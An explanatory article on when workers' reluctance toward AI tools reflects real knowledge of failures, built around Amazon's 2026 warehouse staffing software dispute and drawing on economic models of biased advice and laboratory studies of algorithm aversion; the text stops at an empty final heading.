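# Worker reluctance toward AI tools: when it reflects real knowledge of failures and when it does not

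## What worker reluctance is and the two ways to read it

Worker reluctance toward AI tools is any resistance to a tool that an employer wants its staff to use. It includes refusing to use the tool, using it as little as possible, overriding its recommendations, working around it, and objecting to it aloud. Some reluctant workers have watched the tool fail in ways the people who chose it never see. Others are protecting a habit, their pay or their standing, or wrongly believe they do the task better than the tool. The behaviour can look the same in both cases, and an employer who misreads it may force a bad tool on people who know it is bad, or give up a good one.

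### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon had this problem with its own warehouse managers in 2026. On 18 June Business Insider reported, from internal planning documents, that the company was piloting Full Facility Load Balancing, a program for moving workers around a warehouse during a shift. The software forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving people between roles, according to AI Brief's summary of that report, *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The pilot focused on loading packages into outbound carts. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), planners projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, and hoped to bring the program to every robot-equipped fulfilment centre in North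 America within the year. Amazon disputed the savings figures and said they came from hypothetical models.

A second Business Insider report in July drew on more documents and on messages from the company's internal Slack. Managers had been ignoring the recommendations, working around them, and asking engineers to turn the automation off. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a long account of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, one warehouse manager wrote in soon after Amazon first tested a version that enforced the staffing plan, asking for it to be turned off immediately and promising to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

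Other managers did explain. They said the software recommended cutting staff after brief dips in package volume that did not affect the work, took people away from urgent tasks, and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. They also said workers could not take on new tasks while separate systems synchronised. One manager reported that automated staffing changes had left packages circling the building when they should have gone through on the first pass, and asked for the system to stay off until engineers had fixed it. Another asked whether the software took into account that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

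Amazon's planners read the same events differently. They wrote that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced its output. They recorded that some warehouses carried more staff than they needed, hid hours by editing time records, and exploited loopholes in the software. They also argued that nobody could truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), citing the Business Insider report, quotes one planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Hard enforcement means software that limits how far a manager can depart from the recommendation.

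Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. A spokesperson said the company was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software only gave them better information. The spokesperson also said that the quotations came from an early planning document, that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that the Slack messages came from a few managers in a channel for feedback on the pilot.

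That last point matters because a channel for reporting faults will fill up with reports of faults, so the messages cannot show how often the software went wrong. But the reply does not refute the individual complaints. A comment that does not describe the current system may still have been accurate when someone wrote it. Neither side's account of the dispute compares how a warehouse ran on the software's staffing with how it ran on the managers' own.

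### Two readings of the same behaviour

Worker reluctance can be read as evidence about the tool or as an obstacle to a good tool. On the first reading, managers on the floor see what the sensors and forecasts miss, so when many of them want the tool switched off, an engineer should investigate. On the second, the software balances the whole building better than any one manager can, but it won't deliver that benefit while people keep undoing its work. According to IT之家's account of Amazon's internal documents, the company took the second view. It treated the bypassing as proof that advice alone does not change behaviour, not as a sign that automation had reached a limit.

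The two readings lead to different remedies, and a wrong choice between them is hard to notice afterwards. For example, one of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was a fall in manual staffing interventions. Interventions would fall if engineers repaired the faults, but they would fall just as far if the faults remained and managers lost the power to intervene.

The planners' argument about measurement has some merit. If the software recommends four people for a station and the manager keeps six, nobody finds out how four would have coped. But if overrides had made the algorithm's accuracy impossible to measure, Amazon did not yet know whether habit was spoiling a good model, as the planners also claimed, or protecting the warehouse from a poor one. Enforcing the recommendations is one way to find out, but there are others.

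The two readings can both be true. Some managers wanted to keep people in their own areas to protect output there, and some thought the work needed more people than the software allowed. One manager could hold both views on the same shift. A site leader who pads the staffing and edits the time records may also be the first to see packages going round twice. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports both the loopholes that managers used to add staff hours and the complaints about missing context, and the use of loopholes does not make the complaints false.

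When people's work depends on other people's work, a manager can be right that an area is busy, and the software can still be right to take two people from it if another area is in worse trouble. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used at work, and found that outlook differed by level in the hierarchy. A supply chain analyst complained that when colleagues ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else." Workers lower down mostly judged the system by their own assignments and had little chance to see the overall plan.

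The same interviews also support the opposite reading. Bankers described loan refusals in which the automated system appeared to miss the circumstances of a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They had few ways to enter that context or change the result, but they still had to face the customer. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the worker answers for an outcome determined by the software. It gives people a reason to resist even if they know of no fault in the software and are not attached to old habits. A warehouse manager who must answer for an area's output but no longer controls how many people work there has cause to object even to software that is usually right. The study included 16 interviews, none with the people who designed or bought the systems, so it cannot show how common any of this is or which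 of the contested decisions were mistakes.

An earlier episode at Amazon shows that the right reading of worker reluctance can change over time. Around 2014 the company began building AutoFlow, a program that recommended how many people to put at each station. Its first versions sometimes assigned half an employee to one station and half to another. In the spring of 2019, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021, executives told the managers of a large warehouse in Kent, Washington, to rely on the program and mostly leave it alone, though they could override it if they saw something go wrong. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it." Shobe believed that his department's staff did better than the software, and early results partly supported him, since small shifts in demand sent workers hurrying to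 new stations and back again a couple of hours later. The program then improved, and by 2021 Shobe, now general manager of the building, spoke of relying on it to make the right decisions.

A manager's objection to AutoFlow could thus have been accurate in the spring of 2019 and out of date not long afterwards, without the manager changing their mind. In the 2026 dispute, Amazon can cite this history as a case where patience with a clumsy program worked, while managers can point out that they now make nearly the same complaint about its successor, that it overreacts to small changes in volume, and that they were right last time. Bloomberg Businessweek gives no figures for the early losses or later gains, so the episode doesn't show how much the patience cost.

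### The forms reluctance takes

An override is a worker's decision to depart from what the tool recommends in a particular case. Overrides are the easiest form of reluctance to study because they usually leave a record. A workaround is an unofficial way of doing the task that avoids the tool or its rules, and it tends to leave either no record or a false one. When warehouse managers hide hours by editing time records, the engineers receive wrong figures for how many people the work took and don't learn what the managers knew about the need for those people. Workers without managerial authority also use workarounds. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), which draws on two years of ethnographic research in Amazon fulfilment centres, describes "work games" in which workers subvert a metric while appearing to comply with it.

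Minimal use is even less visible. A crew member at a restaurant or retail chain told Lee and colleagues that staff follow the scheduling system for a while after someone checks on them, "but eventually, we just go back to what we want." The worker explained that they did not much like the system. This may be the clearest statement of habit in the interviews, but the same worker also wondered why the system kept one colleague at the same station day after day, and could not get an answer.

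Private information means facts relevant to a decision that the worker has and that the tool, its buyers or its managers lack. A spill in an aisle or a colleague with a bad back would qualify. The relative speed of Henry and Henrietta may not, since Amazon was already tracking individual productivity closely at the Kent warehouse in 2021. If the company holds such data but has not connected it to the staffing software, the manager has found a design omission. That is worth reporting, but engineers could have found it without visiting the warehouse.

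Two terms from psychology describe opposite errors in the use of advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice, or worse, from a person. A manager who refuses to lend two workers when the software recommends it is showing algorithm aversion only if the manager would have lent them to a colleague on the same evidence. Counts of overrides therefore cannot establish algorithm aversion, because they include refusals that a colleague would also have received. Automation bias is following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a manager sees packages piling up at a station but sends its workers away because the screen recommends it. A company that tries to eliminate algorithm aversion by making it hard to depart from recommendations may increase automation bias. In some of the workplaces that Lee and colleagues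 studied, staff could disagree with a recommendation but had to justify doing so. One recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

A safety objection is a worker's claim that a tool, or the way an employer uses it, will cause harm or serious error. Most of the reported complaints at Amazon concern wasted effort and late packages, and only some of them would count as safety objections. Complaints about staffing can be hard to classify, because staffing determines the pace of work. In 2021 Washington State regulators fined Amazon over a warehouse in the city of DuPont, where they found a direct connection between the fast pace of work and injuries; Amazon appealed. A manager who says that four people cannot cover a station may be defending a productivity score or warning that someone will get hurt.

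### Truth, grounds and motive

People arguing about reluctant workers often confuse three questions: whether the objection is true, whether the worker has good grounds for it, and what motivates it. The answers can vary independently.

The manager who saw packages recirculating and blamed the automated staffing changes had good grounds if the trouble began each time the software moved people and stopped when it was off. The claim could still have been false, because a faulty conveyor might have been the cause. An objection well supported by what the worker has observed is a warranted objection, whether or not it proves correct. An employer who punishes people when their warranted objections prove mistaken will soon hear fewer of them, including the correct ones. An unwarranted objection can also be correct, as when someone who dislikes all staffing software and has barely looked at this program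 says that it overreacts to small dips in volume and happens to be right.

The message about Henry and Henrietta shows that a single remark can raise questions that need separate answers. An engineer can check the software's inputs to see whether it allows for differences between individuals. If the manager has watched the two people work, the manager has grounds for judging how they perform on the floor, but not for saying what data the program receives; the message was, after all, phrased as a question. The motive is unknown. It could have been concern for the work, irritation at losing control, or an assumption about what a small woman of 67 can do.

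Motive gets the most attention in discussions of worker reluctance, though it settles the least about whether a tool works. Paul Drecksler, the editor of Shopifreaks, explained the managers' behaviour by saying that no one likes an algorithm telling them how to do their job, and asked what manager would favour software that may be meant to replace them. A paragraph later he added that the software apparently was not very good. Both remarks may be correct, but the managers' motive neither establishes nor refutes the claim about the software's quality. Amazon's planners made a similar mistake when they attributed overrides to habit and wrote as though this showed that the model was good. Sympathetic observers can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a worker with long experience must be right about this tool. A suspect motive is a good reason to look for evidence that does not depend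 on the worker's word. Such evidence, which the conveyor records might provide, counts the same no matter who drew attention to it.

Getting these questions wrong does more harm as the tools become more capable. Amazon's staffing program is a narrow forecasting system, but many employers now deploy general-purpose AI models, and by late 2026 the strongest of these often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Staff who refuse to use such a tool because an older version made mistakes may be giving up a large part of what they could produce. Employers also give these systems longer stretches of work with less supervision, and methods for monitoring them remain imperfect, so the worker who notices a failure may be the only person in a position to notice it. Even with simpler software, the harm grows with scale. Amazon planned to extend its staffing systems to dozens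 of fulfilment and sorting centres, and any unfixed fault that managers had reported in the pilot would spread to all of them.

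## Theory: how much an objection counts as evidence

When a worker says a tool is faulty, the employer usually has to decide how seriously to take the claim before anyone has investigated it. That depends on whether the worker could know something the employer doesn't, and whether the worker would have complained even if the tool worked. Economists have simple models of both. These models show which features of an objection should change an employer's mind, and roughly how much, though they can't establish whether a particular tool, such as Amazon's staffing software, works.

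### Where private information comes from

Much of what workers know and software lacks, such as a spill in an aisle, is missing from the data, so a better forecasting method will not supply it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek called this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" and used it to argue against central economic planning. He pointed out that a central authority works from statistics, and that whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, though these differences may matter a great deal to a specific decision. A program that counts Henry and Henrietta as interchangeable workers has the same weakness.

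Hayek concluded that the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions, but this is harder to apply within a single firm. He recognized that these people also need to know how their decisions affect everyone else, and in a market, prices give them this information. A warehouse's departments do not bid against each other for workers, so a manager cannot use prices to judge how badly another department needs them. Sensors have also put much of what was local knowledge in 1945 into databases.

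A program that learns from past records also has little to go on in rare cases. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) cites the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who argue that people can help here because they know the context better and can fall back on intuition. This advantage is easy to overstate, because workers have seen few such cases too and probably remember the dramatic ones best.

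Some knowledge is missing from the data because the people who have it cannot put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced nurse, for example, may see that a patient is getting worse without being able to say what the signs were. Employers can find tacit knowledge hard to distinguish from prejudice, because the two can sound identical when a worker tries to explain them. One way to tell them apart is to ask for predictions instead of reasons. If a nurse can pick out in advance the patients a tool will misjudge, the nurse has real knowledge, even without being able to explain it.

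Users also learn from the volume of cases they handle. A buyer comparing tools looks at average scores, while the people who use the chosen tool every day see its individual failures. If a tool is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, a buyer who tries it on 20 cases has a 54% chance of seeing no errors. A worker who runs 50 cases a day will see about three errors every two days. The buyer and the worker can therefore disagree about the tool even when both describe it honestly.

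*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. A model can therefore have high average accuracy and still answer inconsistently. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. The test includes only questions that some model had already failed, so these figures do not estimate how often a tool fails at ordinary work.

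The models also failed at tasks a buyer might not think to test. They did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks, but almost always got logical deduction right, which was the task people did worst on. A buyer who tests a tool on the hard parts of a job and assumes it can do the easy parts may leave the staff to discover its failures.

Kelly and colleagues also found that a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, so a worker who has watched a tool get one case wrong should not be confident that it gets similar cases wrong. They found that about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model answered correctly on only some tries. An engineer who reruns the worker's case once and gets the right answer has therefore not shown that the worker was mistaken.

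### What one objection is worth

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. The odds of the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new tool has a serious fault, which is odds of 1 to 9, and asks one worker about it. If the tool has the fault, 60% of workers would make a vague complaint. If it doesn't, 30% would complain anyway, because they dislike the tool or the change. A vague complaint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, so if the worker makes one, the odds rise to 2 to 9 and the probability to about 18%.

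Suppose the worker names the cases that go wrong and describes the error in a way an engineer can check, and that 36% of workers would do this if the fault existed but only 3% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and the probability of a fault rises to 57%. Workers make specific objections less often than vague ones even when the tool is faulty, but a specific objection is stronger evidence because workers rarely make one about a sound tool.

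A lack of objections is also evidence, and how much it counts depends on what happens to workers who speak up. The table gives results for a workplace where people speak freely and one where managers punish complaints.

| What the employer hears | Probability if there is a fault | Probability if there is none | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague complaint, free speech | 60% | 30% | 18% |
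| Specific, checkable objection | 36% | 3% | 57% |
| No complaint, free speech | 40% | 70% | 6% |
| No complaint, speech punished | 90% | 97% | 9% |
| Complaint, speech punished | 10% | 3% | 27% |

Silence is mildly reassuring when workers can speak freely. If managers punish complaints, silence lowers the employer's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 10% to 9%. A complaint in such a workplace deserves more weight than a vague complaint in a tolerant one, because fewer people would risk punishment without a good reason, but the employer will seldom hear one.

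These percentages are invented, and a real employer will rarely know them. The hardest to judge is how often staff complain about tools that turn out to be fine. An employer can roughly estimate this from how the same staff reacted to earlier software. If they objected to everything, including systems they later relied on, their objection to a new tool is only weak evidence that the tool is faulty.

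A specific objection is also useful because someone can investigate it. For example, a check might confirm a real fault 90% of the time and report one 5% of the time when there is none. If the probability of a fault was 57% before the check, a positive result raises it to 96% and a negative result lowers it to 12%. If the fault is intermittent and the check catches it only half the time, a negative result lowers the probability only to 41%, so the engineer should check again.

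Whether 18% is enough to act on depends on what the action costs. If a serious fault would cost $500,000 and an investigation that would reliably find it in time costs $60,000, the investigation is worth paying for once the probability of a fault exceeds 12%. The original 10% is below that threshold, but one vague complaint raises the probability to 18%, which is above it. Abandoning a useful tool costs far more than investigating it, so it requires stronger evidence.

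Employers can also influence the kind of objections they receive. In *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, Argyres and Mui use game theory to study how an organisation can gain information from dissent while limiting its opportunistic use. They find that "logic-based" and "balanced" rules of engagement can help, because they change what each member stands to gain or lose by speaking. Applied to the example, a rule that asks objectors for reasons should deter empty complaints more than well-founded ones, which raises the likelihood ratio of those that remain. But such a rule would disadvantage the nurse with tacit knowledge unless the employer also accepted predictions.

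### Counting objections

If twenty workers each made the vague complaint independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Twenty ratios of two multiply to more than a million, so the employer could be practically certain of a fault. But if one worker posted the complaint and the other nineteen copied it without checking the tool, they would have copied it whether or not the tool was faulty. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and the probability of a fault stays at 18%, as it was after the first message.

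Even workers who don't copy each other's complaints may be complaining for a shared reason that has nothing to do with the tool, such as a news story about AI and jobs or resentment of the same executive. But a colleague who reads a complaint, tries the same kind of case and gets the same bad result has added real evidence, even if their message just says "me too". The employer has to find out what each person saw before adding up the complaints.

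The number of people who could have objected and didn't also matters. With the figures above, an employer who separately asks twenty workers who speak freely should expect about twelve vague complaints if the tool has a serious fault and six if it has none. Six complaints should therefore lower the probability of a fault from 10% to under 1%, and it takes nine to raise it above 10%. Amazon's reply that its critical messages came from a few managers would be a reason to worry less if the other managers had been asked and had felt free to answer. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether they were content or had given up complaining.

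This arithmetic applies to vague complaints. If one manager has a record of packages circling the building, the record is not wrong just because nineteen other managers saw nothing similar.

### Advice from someone with something to gain

The likelihood ratio already allows roughly for self-interest, since workers who would gain from a tool's removal will complain more often about sound tools. The standard economic model of biased advice, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), also shows what such a person can credibly say. In the model, a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender will in effect report only which of several broad ranges the truth falls into.

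A staffing example shows why. An area needs between 0 and 12 extra people, with every number equally likely, and only its manager knows the true number. The manager always wants two more people than is best for the company. If the company took exact requests at face value, a manager who needed five would ask for seven. Once the company learned to subtract two, the manager would add more, and the company could no longer infer the true number from an exact request.

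A coarser message can still be credible. Suppose the manager says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the need is below or above *a* people. The company sends the midpoint of the matching range, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (*a* + 12)/2 for "high". A manager who needs exactly *a* people wants *a* + 2 and must find the two responses equally good, so *a* + 2 has to lie halfway between them. Then *a* + 2 = *a*/2 + 3, so *a* = 2. The company therefore sends one person when it hears "low", meaning a need below two, and seven when it hears "high", meaning a need between two and twelve.

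If the manager wanted only one extra person, the line would move to four and the message would be more informative. If the manager wanted three extra people, the line would fall to zero, the manager would say "high" whatever the need, and the company would learn nothing. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that, under certain assumptions, reports become more informative as the two parties' preferences get closer.

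A biased worker can still be worth listening to, but the employer should not expect precision from claims it cannot check. If the company can count the packages waiting at a station, the manager's motives no longer limit what it can learn about the queue. The model also assumes that the company knows how large the bias is. Real employers guess, and if they guess too high, they will discount honest warnings along with self-serving ones. Finally, the model assumes that workers shade their reports whenever doing so benefits them. Field experiments can test how often they do.

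### When to leave the worker discretion

An employer can let the worker decide instead of asking for advice. Comparing two kinds of error gives a simple rule for when this is better for the company. Suppose the tool recommends a number of staff, and the best number is that recommendation plus *x*. Only the worker knows *x*, which averages zero. The worker wants *b* more people than would be best for the company. The company's loss is the square of the gap between the number chosen and the best number, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

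If the company imposes the recommendation, the gap is *x* and the average loss is the variance of *x*, written σ². If the worker chooses, the number is always too high by *b* and the loss is *b*². The company should therefore leave the worker discretion when

σ² > *b*².

Suppose the standard deviation of *x* is 4, so its variance is 16. With a bias of 3, the loss from discretion is 9, which is less than 16, so the company does better to allow it. With a bias of 5, the loss is 25, and the company should stick to the tool. In both cases the worker is biased and knows something the tool does not, but the bias outweighs the knowledge only in the second. The answer can also change when the tool improves. If better data cut the standard deviation from 4 to 2, the variance would fall to 4, and the company should no longer allow discretion to the worker with a bias of 3.

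The rule is in the spirit of Dessein (2002), *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, though Dessein makes a harder comparison, between handing over the decision and asking for advice. Dessein finds that an employer should hand over the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the employer's own uncertainty. In the example of the warehouse that needs between 0 and 12 extra people, if the manager's bias is two, the company's average loss is 12 if it ignores the manager and always sends six people, 7 if it asks and gets an answer of "low" or "high", and 4 if the manager decides. The company loses more from the vague advice than from the manager's two extra people.

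Dessein also finds that keeping veto power usually leaves the employer worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which counts against treating "override with approval" as a safe compromise. A worker who expects a veto has reason to propose what the employer will approve instead of what the situation needs.

But some decisions about a tool are yes or no, not a matter of degree. According to *Accept or Reject*, a later paper on the same problem, the advantage of delegation at small biases does not carry over to these decisions. When a worker can only recommend following the tool or not following it, an employer who takes the recommendation gets the same outcome as if the worker had decided. *Accept or Reject* also credits Marco Ottaviani with showing in 2000 that advice beats delegation when the employer is unsure how biased the worker is, and employers usually are unsure.

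The simple rule assumes that the worker knows *x* exactly. If the worker's judgement also contains random error with a standard deviation of 3, the bias and the error each add 9 to the expected loss from discretion. The total is 18, so the company should now follow the tool even though the bias is only 3. An employer that can see afterwards what the best number was can separate the two problems, since bias pushes the worker's choices in one direction and random error scatters them on both sides. The employer can also use such records to measure how good overrides are, which it cannot do from a model alone.

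The rule also offers only two options, full discretion or none. A variance of 16 could come from modest gaps in the tool's information every day, or from a tool that is exactly right in 99 cases out of 100 and off by 40 people in the other. In the second situation, full discretion adds a loss of 9 in every case, although the tool needs correcting in only one of the 100. If the worker may override only by pointing to the unusual fact, and the employer can confirm it, the average loss falls to 0.09. Finally, the rule counts only the company's loss and treats two people too many and two too few as equally bad, so it is the wrong rule if understaffing leads to injuries.

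### Overriding in order to look skilled

Weitzner models workers who all want to be thought high-skill, a motive separate from wanting more staff or an easier shift. A worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, and so does the firm's algorithm. The manager sees both forecasts and, later, the outcome. Half of all workers are high-skill and more accurate than the algorithm, and half are low-skill and less accurate. Workers know which group they are in, but managers don't.

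Without an algorithm, workers have no better option than to report what they actually expect, because only accuracy makes them look good. With an algorithm, the firm would like low-skill workers to follow it and high-skill workers to follow their own judgement. Weitzner proves that workers would not keep to this arrangement. If only high-skill workers ever overrode the algorithm, any override would show that the worker was high-skill, so everyone would want to override. In the equilibrium, where nobody gains by behaving differently, low-skill workers override just often enough that overriding no longer improves their reputation.

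In Weitzner's worked example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. When low-skill workers disagree with the algorithm, they override it about 98.5% of the time. The average forecast is then right 58.5% of the time, so the firm would do better with the algorithm alone. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, accuracy would be 61%. An override is weaker evidence that the algorithm is wrong when low-skill workers also override it. The same figures imply that an override is then right 48% of the time, compared with 52% if only high-skill workers overrode.

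This behaviour fits Weitzner's definition of algorithm aversion, but the workers in the model are not prejudiced against algorithms and reason correctly. They would respond the same way to any forecast that their manager could also see. They also override the algorithm more when it is less accurate, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Overriding then reduces accuracy less, and high-skill workers disagree with the algorithm more often, which makes disagreement look more like skill.

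The remedies Weitzner considers all have drawbacks. Pay that did not depend on performance would remove the incentive to try to look skilled, but might attract mainly low-skill applicants. Showing the algorithm's forecast only to the worker would prevent the manager from comparing it with the worker's forecast, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and a manager would be tempted to look. Hiding the algorithm's forecast until the worker had committed to their own would keep the worker honest, but the worker would have to forecast without the algorithm's help.

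Weitzner says that the model suits important, infrequent decisions, such as a treasurer's forecast of cash flow, because a firm that sees many decisions soon learns who is skilled. It therefore fits Amazon's constant staffing adjustments poorly. It also requires workers to know how good they are, which many don't, and it applies only where following the algorithm makes a person look worse. A 2013 study that Weitzner cites supports this last premise for doctors, since patients gave lower ratings to those who used computerised recommendations. The incentive was reversed for the recruiting director who told Lee and colleagues that departing from the system needed defending. In that office, a worker who cared about reputation would follow recommendations even when they looked wrong.

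### Why reluctant staff can improve decisions

In all these models reluctance is useful only if the worker knows something, but Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) show in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* that it can be useful even if the worker knows nothing. In their model, an informed decision maker selects a project, and an implementer, who may have no information about which project is better, carries it out. Each has personal preferences between the projects, and success depends on both the choice and the implementation. A 2005 draft of the paper described its subject as "passive resistance" in the chain of command.

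Landier and colleagues identify two benefits of dissent between decision makers and the people who implement their choices. Dissent encourages decision makers to use objective information, and it makes their choices more credible. For example, an executive may like one vendor's tool when the trial results favour another's. If the staff share the executive's taste, they will work hard at the favourite whatever the trial found, so the executive can ignore the results. If they don't, they will make an effort with it only when they believe the evidence supports it, so an executive who needs their effort has a reason to go by the trial. Because the staff know this, they can also take the final choice more seriously as a sign that the tool is good. The drawback of dissent is that implementers who dislike a project are less motivated to make it work, even when it is the right one.

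The benefit depends on the executive needing the staff's cooperation and on the staff's reluctance responding to evidence. Hard enforcement of the kind Amazon planned would weaken the need for cooperation. Software that imposes its own staffing plan depends less on managers' trust, so the executives who chose it would have less reason to make sure it deserved that trust. Staff who would be reluctant to use any tool also give an executive no reason to choose a good one.

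## Laboratory experiments on rejecting and accepting algorithms

An objection to a tool is weaker evidence that the tool fails if people often object to tools that work. Employers can rarely observe how often people object to working tools, but psychologists can in a laboratory, where they choose the tool and know how accurate it is. Their experiments show that people sometimes reject an algorithm that would outperform them, and sometimes give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

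### Rejecting a better model after seeing its mistakes

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people, most of them young, played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each applicant, all of whom were real past students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They then predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. The researchers had also built a statistical model that used the same eight facts, and they told participants that thoughtful analysts had built it.

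The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers. A third saw both their own results and the model's, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

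Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat them in practice. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in two online studies, of 410 and 1,036 people, in which participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants were off by about eight places on average, and the model by about four. In the smaller study, however, the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model do better. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot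 fully explain it.

Participants in the first study overestimated both the model's accuracy and their own. Those who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time and that they themselves would do so 37% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true rates were about 18% and 14%. People who had watched only the model gave it a lower estimate of 28%, which was closer to the truth, but still put themselves at 33%. They were right to think less of the model but wrong to remain so confident in themselves. Similarly, a worker can correctly see that a tool falls short of what the vendor promised, yet wrongly conclude that the old way was better.

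Participants in the later studies also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In the admissions task, they thought people were better at detecting exceptions too, even though participants had only the same eight facts as the model. People can therefore believe they have private information when they have none, although a warehouse manager who can see the floor may well be better at detecting exceptions.

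### The appeal of slight control

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output. In the first study, 288 people predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

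The second study, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. The people allowed to make changes also forecast more accurately on average, because more of them relied on the model.

An adjustment of two percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles. If participants had wanted control to correct particular mistakes, the size of the adjustment should have mattered more. Their wish for control was therefore poor evidence that they knew of any mistakes. A third study found that people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

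An employer could easily use these results to make a good tool acceptable, but the same method would probably work for a bad one. If Amazon's hard enforcement still let managers move one or two people, many might stop complaining, even though a manager who knew that an area was six people short still couldn't fix it. A fall in complaints after such a change is therefore weak evidence that the tool is good.

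### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Someone who bets on their own forecast over an algorithm's may distrust algorithms or may ignore all advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, separated these explanations by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both labels were true because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses.

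The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143, saw the advice of 163 and changed to 153 would score 0.5 for moving halfway to the advice. The average score was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The algorithm label also raised the score from 0.21 to 0.37 for predictions of songs' chart positions, and from 0.26 to 0.38 for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

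The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. In the airline passenger task, 88% chose to have an algorithm's estimate determine their pay when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% when it was their own. These people had not yet seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the result is compatible with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before seeing any results.

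People can also prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. They moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards the algorithm's figure, although Logg and colleagues argue that they should have adopted it outright to be as accurate as possible.

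One experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts of political and business events were less accurate than the public's. Of the paper's results, this one bears most directly on experienced workers, and it suggests that experience can make people too confident to take help. But the accuracy comparison rests on three events, and the groups differed in more than expertise, including in gender (67 of the 70 professionals were men). The professionals also resisted advice in general, so replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have overcome their reluctance.

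### What the larger syntheses found

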